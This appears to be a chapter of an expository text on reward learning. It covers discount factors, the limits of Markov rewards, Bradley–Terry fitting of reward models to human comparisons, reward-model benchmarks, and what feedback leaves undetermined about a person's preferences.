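| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

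The first five routes determine all the rewards. For example, with γ = 0.9, staying on the high path for one step before jumping down has to be worth 60, and what follows that step is worth 70, so the reward for the step is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −3 / 0.1 = −30, while staying on the middle path forever is worth −20, so the two routes are in the wrong order. Pitis shows that this happens for every fixed γ.

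The designer's utilities are rational in that they satisfy the seven axioms Pitis proposes, which include the usual four, and they can be written as a reward function if the discount can vary. The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives each step along the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Staying on the path forever is worth 25 / 0.5 = 50, and staying for one step before jumping down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as the designer wanted.

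A fixed γ still gets the best policy right. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is a reward whose optimal values equal the true utilities of acting optimally. The errors affect only suboptimal policies, but training often ends with one of those. For example, an agent that never learned to jump would prefer the middle path to the high one. Researchers continue to develop variable discounts. *AdaGamma* (2026) makes the discount depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general forms of discounting with attitudes to risk.

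### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three kinds of task that people commonly want an agent to do.

Suppose Ana gives an agent a multi-objective task: she wants her food to be both cheap and healthy, and judges a policy by the goal it does worse on. One policy scores 10 for cheapness and 0 for health, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 on both. Ana prefers the balanced policy. But a single reward that weights the goals equally gives the policies 5, 5 and 4, and unequal weights raise one of the first two above 5 while leaving the balanced policy at 4. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule ranks policies as a weighted sum of those rewards would. This excludes Ana's rule and, except in degenerate cases, strict priorities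 and limits such as "as healthy as possible, provided it costs less than £80".

Risk-sensitive tasks call for caution about the total return. Suppose Ana's utility is the square root of what she saves over the year, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before. Saving £9 raises her utility from 0 to 3 if she has saved nothing, but only from 4 to 5 if she has already saved £16, so the same step needs a reward of 3 in one case and 1 in the other. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank every conceivable history the same way must have returns that differ only in scale and zero point. A designer therefore can't make an agent more cautious by finding another Markov reward with the same ranking of histories. Some environments are exceptions, such as those where each state can be reached in only one way and so reveals the whole history.

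Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what the agent *could* do. Ana might want the assistant always to be able to cancel an order, whether or not it ever cancels one. In any one environment, a designer can express this by penalising every state in which the assistant can't cancel. But no single reward function expresses it in every environment, because a state that allows cancellation with one shop may not allow it with another. A reward model that took each shop's terms as input would do better, since the terms would then be part of the state.

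How much these limits matter depends on what a reward has to get right. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, arguing that training rarely finds the best one. This is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, but a reward that ranks two terrible policies in the wrong order may do no harm. They leave open how much a principal would lose by using the closest available Markov reward, which is probably the more useful question for a developer.

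### Whether people satisfy the axioms

Completeness is doubtful for important choices. Ana may be unable to rank a job that lets her see more of her mother against one that pays much better. She isn't indifferent, because then an extra £100 a year on either job would settle the matter. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that may be incomparable in this way. If a feedback form makes Ana choose anyway, the reward model will learn a ranking she never had.

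People's choices can also form a cycle. Suppose Ana buys the better of two bottles of wine when it costs £2 more, but not when it costs £4 more. She picks a £14 bottle over a £12 one, the £12 bottle over a £10 one, and the £10 bottle over the £14 one. No set of scores can match all three choices. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how they pursue them, so people who choose inconsistently may still have consistent goals. That is a fair defence of the reward hypothesis, but it helps developers less, because they have to learn the goals from the choices.

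Ordinary risk aversion is compatible with the first four axioms. Ana's square-root utility satisfies them and violates only the fifth. Other common attitudes to risk violate independence. Someone may prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of the option with the same prize in the first pair, and otherwise nothing, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs. Someone with these preferences doesn't have even a utility function over whole histories.

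People also care about how an outcome is reached. If the assistant gets Ana a refund by lying, she may be unhappy even though the money is the same. A utility over whole histories can account for this because the lie is part of the history. So can a Markov reward, if a lie is equally bad whenever it occurs. But cancelling Friday's dinner may be fine unless the assistant promised on Monday that it would go ahead, so the reward for cancelling depends on the past.

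Risks that never materialise are harder to account for. If a delivery driver runs three red lights and arrives safely, should Ana judge the delivery by what happened or by what could have happened? Pitis notes that comparing trajectories leaves this unclear. He instead defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, which accounts for every risk, but he concedes that people have no obvious way to express such preferences.

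### Ways round the limits

One reply to the counterexamples is to put the relevant history into the state. If the state records what Ana ate last, a reward of 6 for a change and 1 for a repeat represents her preferences about fish and pasta. Pitis gives a general construction, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about the future. This can produce infinitely many states even when the original number is small. Some researchers use "reward machines", small programs that track a few facts, such as whether Ana has already had a takeaway this weekend.

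With enough history in the state, the fifth axiom is no longer an obstacle, but the first four are still necessary. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty for variance. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and then chooses another 0 or 1 to add to it. Suppose Ana subtracts three times the variance from the average total. Always choosing 1 is worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first number always makes the total 1 and so is worth 1. The agent can learn to do this from a reward if the state records the first number. But by the same rule, Ana would refuse a free coin toss that pays £1 on heads and nothing on tails, which is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, even though she would accept £1 for certain. That violates independence, and adding more history to the state doesn't fix it.

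Another option is to keep several rewards and combine them by a rule other than a weighted sum. Algorithms exist for several such rules. Each reward is still Markov, so each goal has to satisfy all five axioms. The combined ranking doesn't have to, though it still needs completeness and transitivity to rank every pair of policies. Strict priorities violate continuity, because no chance of improving a lower-priority goal makes up for any loss on a higher-priority one.

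Preferences that include a limit on an average can violate independence, as another example from Bowling and colleagues shows. Suppose Ana wants the best food she can get without overspending on average. A lavish plan has a quality of 1 and goes £10 over budget, and a frugal plan has a quality of 0 and comes in £10 under. A coin toss between them just meets the budget on average, so she prefers the toss to the lavish plan. Now suppose each option is mixed with an equal chance of the frugal plan. The toss becomes a 25% chance of the lavish plan, with an average quality of 0.25. The lavish option becomes a 50% chance of the lavish plan, with an average quality of 0.5, and it now meets the budget, so her preference reverses. This seems a reasonable way to run a household, so perhaps independence is too strict here. But if going over budget is bad because of what happens afterwards, such as overdraft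 fees, a utility function that includes those consequences would avoid the reversal.

A developer can also score whole transcripts. The agent then receives a single score at the end of the task, which can be the utility itself. This needs only the first four axioms, and it suits short tasks such as answering a question. But the agent has to work out which of its steps earned the score, and the transcript has to contain everything Ana cares about. A transcript of one grocery order doesn't show that she had the same dinner yesterday, so scoring each order separately has the same problem as scoring each step separately.

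### Why existence is not enough

Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour does. Their reward can depend on the whole history, so the argument is compatible with Abel and colleagues' result. In the weekend example, the reward is 1 on Sunday morning unless Ana had two takeaways, which makes the three acceptable policies optimal and the fourth worse.

The argument doesn't need the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms either, because it only sorts histories into acceptable and unacceptable. This makes it very general but limits what the reward can express. When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no policy that is certain to produce an acceptable history. The best policy for this reward then maximises the probability of one, and if Ana accepts neither a late delivery nor food poisoning, it treats them as equally bad.

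Ana's dinners also show why such a reward is hard to learn from a practical number of judgements. With ten dishes to choose from, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 dinners, so a million judgements would cover one in every hundred trillion. For any sequence Ana hadn't judged, some reward functions that fit all her answers would score it as acceptable and others as unacceptable. A reward model can score these sequences only by assuming that similar sequences deserve similar scores, which works only if it uses the similarities that matter.

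Bowling et al. and Abel et al. both prove that rewards exist and give efficient algorithms for constructing them. But Bowling et al.'s algorithm needs a complete set of preferences between gambles over histories, and Abel et al.'s needs the full set of acceptable policies and every transition probability. A real principal can supply only a small sample of her preferences, and some of her answers will be mistakes.

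## How a reward model is fitted to human feedback

Fitting a reward model means turning a small and partly mistaken set of judgements into a rule that can score behaviour nobody has judged. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. The agent produces samples of its behaviour, such as two drafts of Ana's spending report.
2. Ana, or someone judging for her, picks the better one.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

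The last step needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Researchers assume that Ana usually picks the option with the higher score, and does so more reliably the bigger the difference between the scores. If they assumed she always did, a single slip could make her choices impossible to fit.

### From choices to scores

The usual version of this assumption is the **Bradley–Terry model**, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

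P(A over B) = exp *r̂*(A) / [ exp *r̂*(A) + exp *r̂*(B) ]

Here exp *x* means e to the power *x*. The odds of choosing A are exp(*r̂*(A) − *r̂*(B)) to 1, so the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds.

If 75% of choices favour A over B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. If 75% of choices also favour B over C, those scores differ by another 1.10. A's score is then 2.20 higher than C's, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90% of choices will favour A over C. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess. A player with a 75% chance of winning is rated about 191 points above the opponent, and these gaps add up in the same way.

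The prediction can be wrong. Suppose many comparisons show that the first two rates are both 75%, but Ana then chooses A over C in only 75 of 100 comparisons. The model predicts about 90, give or take 3, so this result would be strong evidence against the model.

Such failures are likely when some comparisons are much easier than others. Suppose A is the same report as B with one typo corrected, while C has a completely different layout. Ana might choose A over B 99% of the time, because the typo is the only difference, and choose B over C half the time. The model predicts that she will choose A over C 99% of the time, but correcting one typo is unlikely to decide her choice between two very different layouts.

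### Fitting the scores

The training algorithm measures the fit with the **cross-entropy loss**. For each comparison, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. For two responses to the same prompt, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it as

loss = log [ 1 + exp( *r̂*(rejected) − *r̂*(chosen) ) ]

Minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of all the choices together. Suppose Ana compares A and B four times and picks A three times. If A and B have equal scores, the total loss is 2.77. The loss reaches its minimum of 2.25 when A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10, because the predicted rate of choosing A then matches the observed 75%. If A's score is higher by 3, the loss rises to 3.19 because the model gives too low a probability to the one choice of B.

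In practice, the algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The same weights produce every score, so each comparison also changes the scores of similar responses. Choices to which the network gave a low probability have more influence. A choice it had given a probability of 25% pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down 15 times as strongly as one it had given 95%.

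If Ana picks A all four times, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this partly by penalising large weights in the network. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability then stays between 5% and 95%, so one careless answer adds at most 3.0 to the loss. The assumption also means that a 75% preference implies a gap of about 1.25 instead of 1.10, so the same choices can produce different rewards depending on what the designer assumes about mistakes.

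When people compare clips of behaviour instead of single responses, the reward model scores every step and the formula uses the totals:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp Σ*r̂*(clip 1) / [ exp Σ*r̂*(clip 1) + exp Σ*r̂*(clip 2) ]

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 over clip 2) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 over clip 1) ]

In the second line, the sum covers all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she called the clips equally good, both are ½. Suppose the steps of clip 1 score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the steps of clip 2 score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 1.6 and 0.5, so the model predicts that about 75% of choices will favour clip 1. A single comparison doesn't show which step made the difference. The network has to learn this from many clips that share some features and not others.

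When the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every step's score leaves all these probabilities unchanged. This is the simplest of the ambiguities that the next section covers.

### The founding experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. They could then train the agent on human comparisons and measure the result against the true reward.

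Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. They could also rate the two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. The researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the data and mostly asked about pairs on which those models disagreed. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with artificial labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

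In the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier. Labels from people ranged from half as efficient as artificial labels to equally efficient, except on one task, where they worked better.

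The Atari results were more mixed. The contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the agents improved substantially at most of the games. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, agents trained on artificial labels never matched those trained on the real score. On the driving game *Enduro*, agents trained on human judgements did better than those trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking while the game gave points only for overtaking.

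Several things went wrong:

- On *Qbert*, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.
- On *Pong*, in a test with artificial labels that all came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.
- Asking about the pairs on which the reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks.
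- Training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one.

The *Pong* result is the most important of these. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the agent's clumsy early play, and that part was no longer enough once the agent improved. The researchers avoided the problem by collecting labels throughout training.

This was good evidence that ordinary people can teach a task cheaply. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari run. But each result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks. The tests also used tasks for which a suitable reward was known to exist, whereas one may not exist for Ana's preferences. The researchers removed the robots' penalties for using too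 much force, because an evaluator can't see force in a video.

The researchers also found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent numerical scores. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked better than even the exact total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so much in size. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

### Other evidence about what the principal wants

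Comparisons aren't the only evidence Ana gives. She might write the report herself, edit the assistant's draft, tell it to keep to one page, or stop it halfway through. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all of these as choices that people make, somewhat unreliably, in the light of a reward:

P(*c*) = exp( β E *r*(*c*) ) / Σ exp( β E *r*(*c′*) )

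The sum covers every option *c′* that Ana could have chosen. E *r*(*c*) is the expected reward of the behaviour that option *c* stands for, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

To use the formula, a designer has to decide what the options were and what behaviour each of them stands for. Jeon and colleagues do this for many kinds of feedback, including these:

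| What Ana does | What she could have chosen | What each choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two samples | Either sample | The sample itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Any way of doing the task | That way of doing it |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Any push | The planned movement, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the agent off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there or carrying on as planned |
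| Gives praise or punishment | Either one | What the agent did or what she expected it to do |
| Gives an instruction | Any instruction | Behaviour picked at random from what fits the instruction |
| Writes a reward function | Any reward function she considered | The behaviour it would produce |

Suppose the assistant is about to place a £300 grocery order and Ana stops it. Beforehand, the assistant assigned equal probability to the order being worth −2 or +1 to her, with stopping worth 0. At β = 1, she would stop an order worth −2 about 88% of the time and an order worth +1 about 27% of the time. The probability that she dislikes the order therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If the assistant instead assumes that she chooses more carefully, with β = 3, the probability rises to about 95%.

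The inferred preference also depends on which options the assistant assumes the person had. If Ana cooks pasta because the fishmonger is closed, an assistant that assumes fish was available will wrongly infer that she prefers pasta. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any feedback that doesn't state the options explicitly.

Demonstrations are also harder to use because the sum covers every possible course of action. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method described by Yu and colleagues, applies essentially this formula to demonstrations. An algorithm can calculate the sum exactly in small problems, but has to estimate it from a sample in larger ones. Comparisons have a large practical advantage because the sum for each one has only two terms.

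The shared formula makes it easier to combine different kinds of evidence, because each kind provides information about the same reward. This doesn't show that people choose as the formula assumes. A designer with enough freedom to pick the options, their meanings and β can make the formula fit almost any behaviour, so those assumptions need separate evidence.

### Scores, written judgements and rubrics

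Developers used several forms of reward model for language models in 2025 and 2026. A **scalar reward model** takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. It is usually a language model retrained with the Bradley–Terry loss. It is fast, but it does not explain its scores.

A **generative reward model** writes an assessment before giving a score or naming the better response. Developers can train one on the same comparisons. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained such models by reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples, with a reward of +1 when the final choice matched the recorded preference and −1 when it didn't. This reward depends only on the final choice, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its choice that way.

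A **rubric** divides the judgement into separate criteria, each with a weight. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the formula

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ₖ *s*(*c*ₖ, *x*, *y*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, *c*ₖ is a criterion, *w*ₖ is its weight and *s* is the score on that criterion. Suppose a rubric for Ana's spending report gives a weight of 5 to correct figures, 3 to totals for each category and 2 to fitting on one page. A report with correct figures that fits on one page but has no category totals scores 5 + 2 = 7 out of 10.

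A language model usually judges whether a response meets each criterion. If it can only answer yes or no, many responses get the same score. *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces these ties by scoring each criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If two responses pass a criterion with probabilities of 95% and 60%, they score 0.90 and 0.20 instead of 1 each. This helps only if the judge's confidence correlates with quality.

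Rubrics are easier to inspect than a single number, and Ana can change a weight without collecting new comparisons, but a developer or a model has to choose the criteria. Some developers use one list of principles, often called a constitution, for every prompt, and others have a model write a new rubric for each prompt. Kawabata and Sugawara found that a bad rubric can be worse than none. On 300 difficult comparisons, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the preferred response 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. GPT-5 sorted the rubrics into good and poor partly by how well they separated the preferred response from the other, so some of this gap comes from the sorting, but the drop below 61.0% is still a useful warning.

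Unlike all of these, programmatic checks aren't learned from anyone's judgements. A program can test whether code runs correctly, whether a maths answer matches the known solution, or whether the figures in Ana's report add up. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A check avoids the errors of a fitted model, but it covers only what the programmer thought to test, so a report whose totals are all correct can still be useless to Ana. Some rubrics use a program to check some criteria and a model to judge the rest.

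### How developers test reward models

The basic test of a reward model is to hold back some comparisons during training and count how often the model scores the preferred response higher. Public benchmarks do something similar with a shared set of examples.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

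The best model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 on average. It scored 98.4% on recognising responses that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter *u*. A reward model with a high average can therefore still be weak at the skill a developer wants to train.

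Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose harder cases for *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 pairs of responses. In many pairs, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The scalar and generative reward models they tested scored between 45% and 51%, while guessing would score 50%. The researchers selected pairs that tend to mislead reward models, so these scores don't show that reward models are usually no better than guessing.

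The researchers also asked seven language models to judge the pairs with and without rubrics. The judges were right 39–57% of the time without a rubric, 47–60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73–85% with rubrics written by human experts. Having a model write more rubrics, or revise them repeatedly, barely helped.

In one example, a user asked how much "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings, but didn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric called for a response that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured a response that assumed 3%. Good criteria clearly help, but to write them the experts had to work out what each user needed, which is much of what a reward model is supposed to learn.

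### What the accuracy figures mean

People don't always agree on which response is better, and this limits a reward model's measured accuracy. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that the people labelling its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

If people disagree equally often on every pair, that rate means each person picks the more popular response about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Even a model that always identified the more popular response would then match only about 84% of individual labels. If the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs, the limit is lower. A reward model that matches 75% of such labels may therefore be close to the best possible. However, the combined labels of a varied group don't represent any one person's preferences.

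RewardBench 2 mostly avoids this limit by using responses whose correctness can be checked. This makes its scores easier to interpret but leaves out many questions of taste on which people disagree.

High accuracy on held-out comparisons is good evidence that a reward model generalizes to new examples of the same kind. It doesn't show that the people who made the comparisons were right. It also measures only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. The reward model in the earlier example ranked all the steps of Ana's report correctly and still led the assistant to hand in unchecked work. Developers can partly test the gaps by checking whether about 75% of people agree with the model on pairs where it predicts a 75% preference. Neither test covers the unfamiliar responses that an agent may find while training on the scores.

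The more accurate of two well-tested reward models may not be the better one to train on. Malik and colleagues found that training can go much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language model, so they advise against simply choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

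## What the feedback leaves undetermined

More feedback corrects some of a reward model's errors, but others would remain no matter how many questions Ana answered. Several reward functions may fit everything she says and does. The designer may be wrong about how her answers relate to what she wants. And if the answers come from many people who disagree, a single score has to represent them all.

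### Different rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell pointed out the most extreme case in their 2000 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. If every step of an endless task earns the same reward, all policies have the same return, so every policy is optimal. With a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, the return is 10 whatever Ana does. The hypothesis that Ana doesn't care what happens is therefore consistent with any behaviour, and an algorithm needs another criterion to reject it. Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

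Many less absurd rewards also fit. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described **potential-based shaping**, which changes a reward without changing which policies are best. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with 0 for the end of the task, and define a new reward:

*r′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

(The reward here can depend on the next state, *s′*, as well as on the current state and action.) Over a course of action that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

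[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The second bracket cancels the γΦ(*s*₁) from the first. Later terms cancel in the same way, so after *n* steps only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. The first term becomes zero when the task ends, or tends to zero if it never does. Every course of action that starts in *s*₀ therefore gains the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

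Take Ana's spending report again, and let Φ be 10 for a checked draft and 0 otherwise:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Handing in the unchecked report | 5 | 5 |
| Checking the report | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Handing in the checked report | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Return from handing it in unchecked | 5 | 5 |
| Return from checking first | 8 | 8 |

The shaped reward only gives the credit for the checked report in advance. Someone who watched Ana write her own reports couldn't tell which of the two rewards she had.

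Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless in an endless task, but it can change the best choice when the number of steps varies. Ana's report can take one step or two. Suppose she compares single steps, and the reward model ends up 4 too low on all of them, which her comparisons can't reveal. Handing in the unchecked report now earns 1, while checking first earns −5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.4, so the assistant stops checking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal will try to get there quickly. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at each step, the agent gains 1 point per step and avoids the goal for as long as it can.

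### What each kind of feedback settles

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of feedback would leave undetermined about the reward function, even with unlimited data. The table gives the main results. It leaves out rewards for impossible steps, which no feedback can determine.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
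|---|---|
| Every action a perfect expert might take in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choices of someone who errs more often when errors cost less | Shaping, and how an action's reward is split among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping in which all starting states have the same Φ |
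| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |
| Choices between gambles over complete histories | The scale, and shaping in which all starting states have the same Φ |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about Ana's utility function than error-free ones. If she chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, how often she picks the worse of two options shows how far apart they are in utility, whereas error-free answers would show only their order.

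Knowing how a judge ranks outcomes isn't enough to choose between actions when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that either loses 10 or wins a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, but −0.5 if the prize is 9. In both cases an error-free judge prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so an agent can't learn from her comparisons of these outcomes whether to take the risk.

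The "nothing" in the table is consistent with the example in which every score was 4 too low, because the two involve different comparisons. Skalse and colleagues let people compare clips of different lengths, including a single step against no step at all, which would expose the error. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers, had people compare clips of equal length, which leaves the constant undetermined.

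### Which ambiguities do harm

If the agent works in the environment that produced the feedback, most of these ambiguities are harmless, because all the rewards that fit the feedback have the same best policies. Error-free comparisons are the main exception, for the reason just given. Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best ones, so it doesn't mislead an agent whose training stops early.

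Two reward functions that fit the same choices can imply different choices when the environment changes. Suppose Ana can order from a supermarket that delivers on time 90% of the time, or use a corner shop that is always worth 6 to her. A supermarket order is worth 10 to her if it is on time and 0 if it is late, so its average value is 9. A reward of 8 for an on-time order and 18 for a late one also averages 9. Both rewards fit her choice of the supermarket, although the second wrongly values late orders more than on-time ones. Then a strike makes half the deliveries late. The true average falls to 5, so Ana would rather use the corner shop. The wrong reward now averages 13, so an assistant trained on it keeps ordering from the supermarket and collects more reward the longer the strike lasts.

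Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. The proof applies to rewards that depend on an action's result and to evidence that reveals only average values, as demonstrations do. Asking Ana to compare a late delivery with a punctual one would resolve the ambiguity, as would watching her during a strike. Developers therefore have good reason to combine several kinds of feedback and collect it under varied conditions.

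### Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

All of these results assume that the designer knows how Ana's choices depend on her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What Ana does depends on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into actions. They call the second part her planner, and it includes all her biases and mistakes.
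2. Watching her can reveal at most her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation.
3. For any reward whatever, some planner turns it into that policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. So behaviour alone rules out no reward.
4. The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, which they define as the one with the shortest computer program.
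5. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Every explanation has to reproduce Ana's policy, and "she wants to do exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to a description of that policy.
6. The true explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which Ana wants the opposite of what she really wants and always acts against her wants. Writing it takes little more than two minus signs.
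7. The true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to separate her values from her biases.

Suppose Ana buys crisps every week. She may like them and shop sensibly, or she may hate them and reliably buy what she hates. An assistant that acts on the second explanation, and is better than Ana at getting what she wants, will keep crisps away from her. Observing her in more shops doesn't settle which explanation is right, because both fit those purchases too.

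The third step is a trivial proof, and the fifth and sixth hold in any reasonable programming language. The seventh is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how messy human biases are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person would have to include facts like these. But the argument matters even without the seventh step, because a preference for simplicity is of little use if it can't distinguish Ana's values from their opposite. The proof does allow the two explanations to differ slightly in length, without settling which is longer, and five extra bits would make the longer one 32 times less likely under the usual rule.

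In practice, nobody starts with so few assumptions. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will let us infer what someone wants. Such assumptions seem likely to rule out the worst cases. Assuming only that Ana gets what she wants more often than she would by chance rules out the mirror image, and assuming that she wants something rules out the reward of zero.

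Finer distinctions need stronger assumptions, though. Ana might buy crisps every week because she likes them or because they are next to the till. An assistant that treats her mistakes as random will grow more certain with each purchase that she likes them. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since her answers are also behaviour, and a designer has to assume something about how she produces them. If that assumption is wrong, collecting more answers makes the reward model more confident without making it more accurate.

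### Whether people judge a clip by its rewards

The standard assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward may be wrong in just this way. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by **regret**, which is how much return the agent gave up at each step by not taking the best action:

regret = Σ [ *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

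In the original version of Ana's report, checking the draft is the best action, so it has no regret, while handing it in unchecked has a regret of 8 − 5 = 3. If Ana compares these two steps by their rewards, −1 and 5, she prefers handing the draft in unchecked, with odds of about 400 to 1. If she compares them by regret, she prefers checking, with odds of about 20 to 1. The second preference seems much more natural, because anyone who knows what checking is for will take its result into account.

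To test this, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them about a delivery van that moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a small amount for each move. After some practice driving the van, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed the data of people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

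They then measured how well each assumption predicted preferences that they hadn't used for fitting. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, which corresponds to giving the recorded answers a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, but was still far from fully explaining them. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van ended up better placed than it started.

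The choice of assumption mattered most when data was scarce. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, reward models that assumed regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those that assumed total reward. Both kinds of model always led to near-optimal driving with 180 or more preferences. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help the total-reward models, and without those comparisons, these models led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

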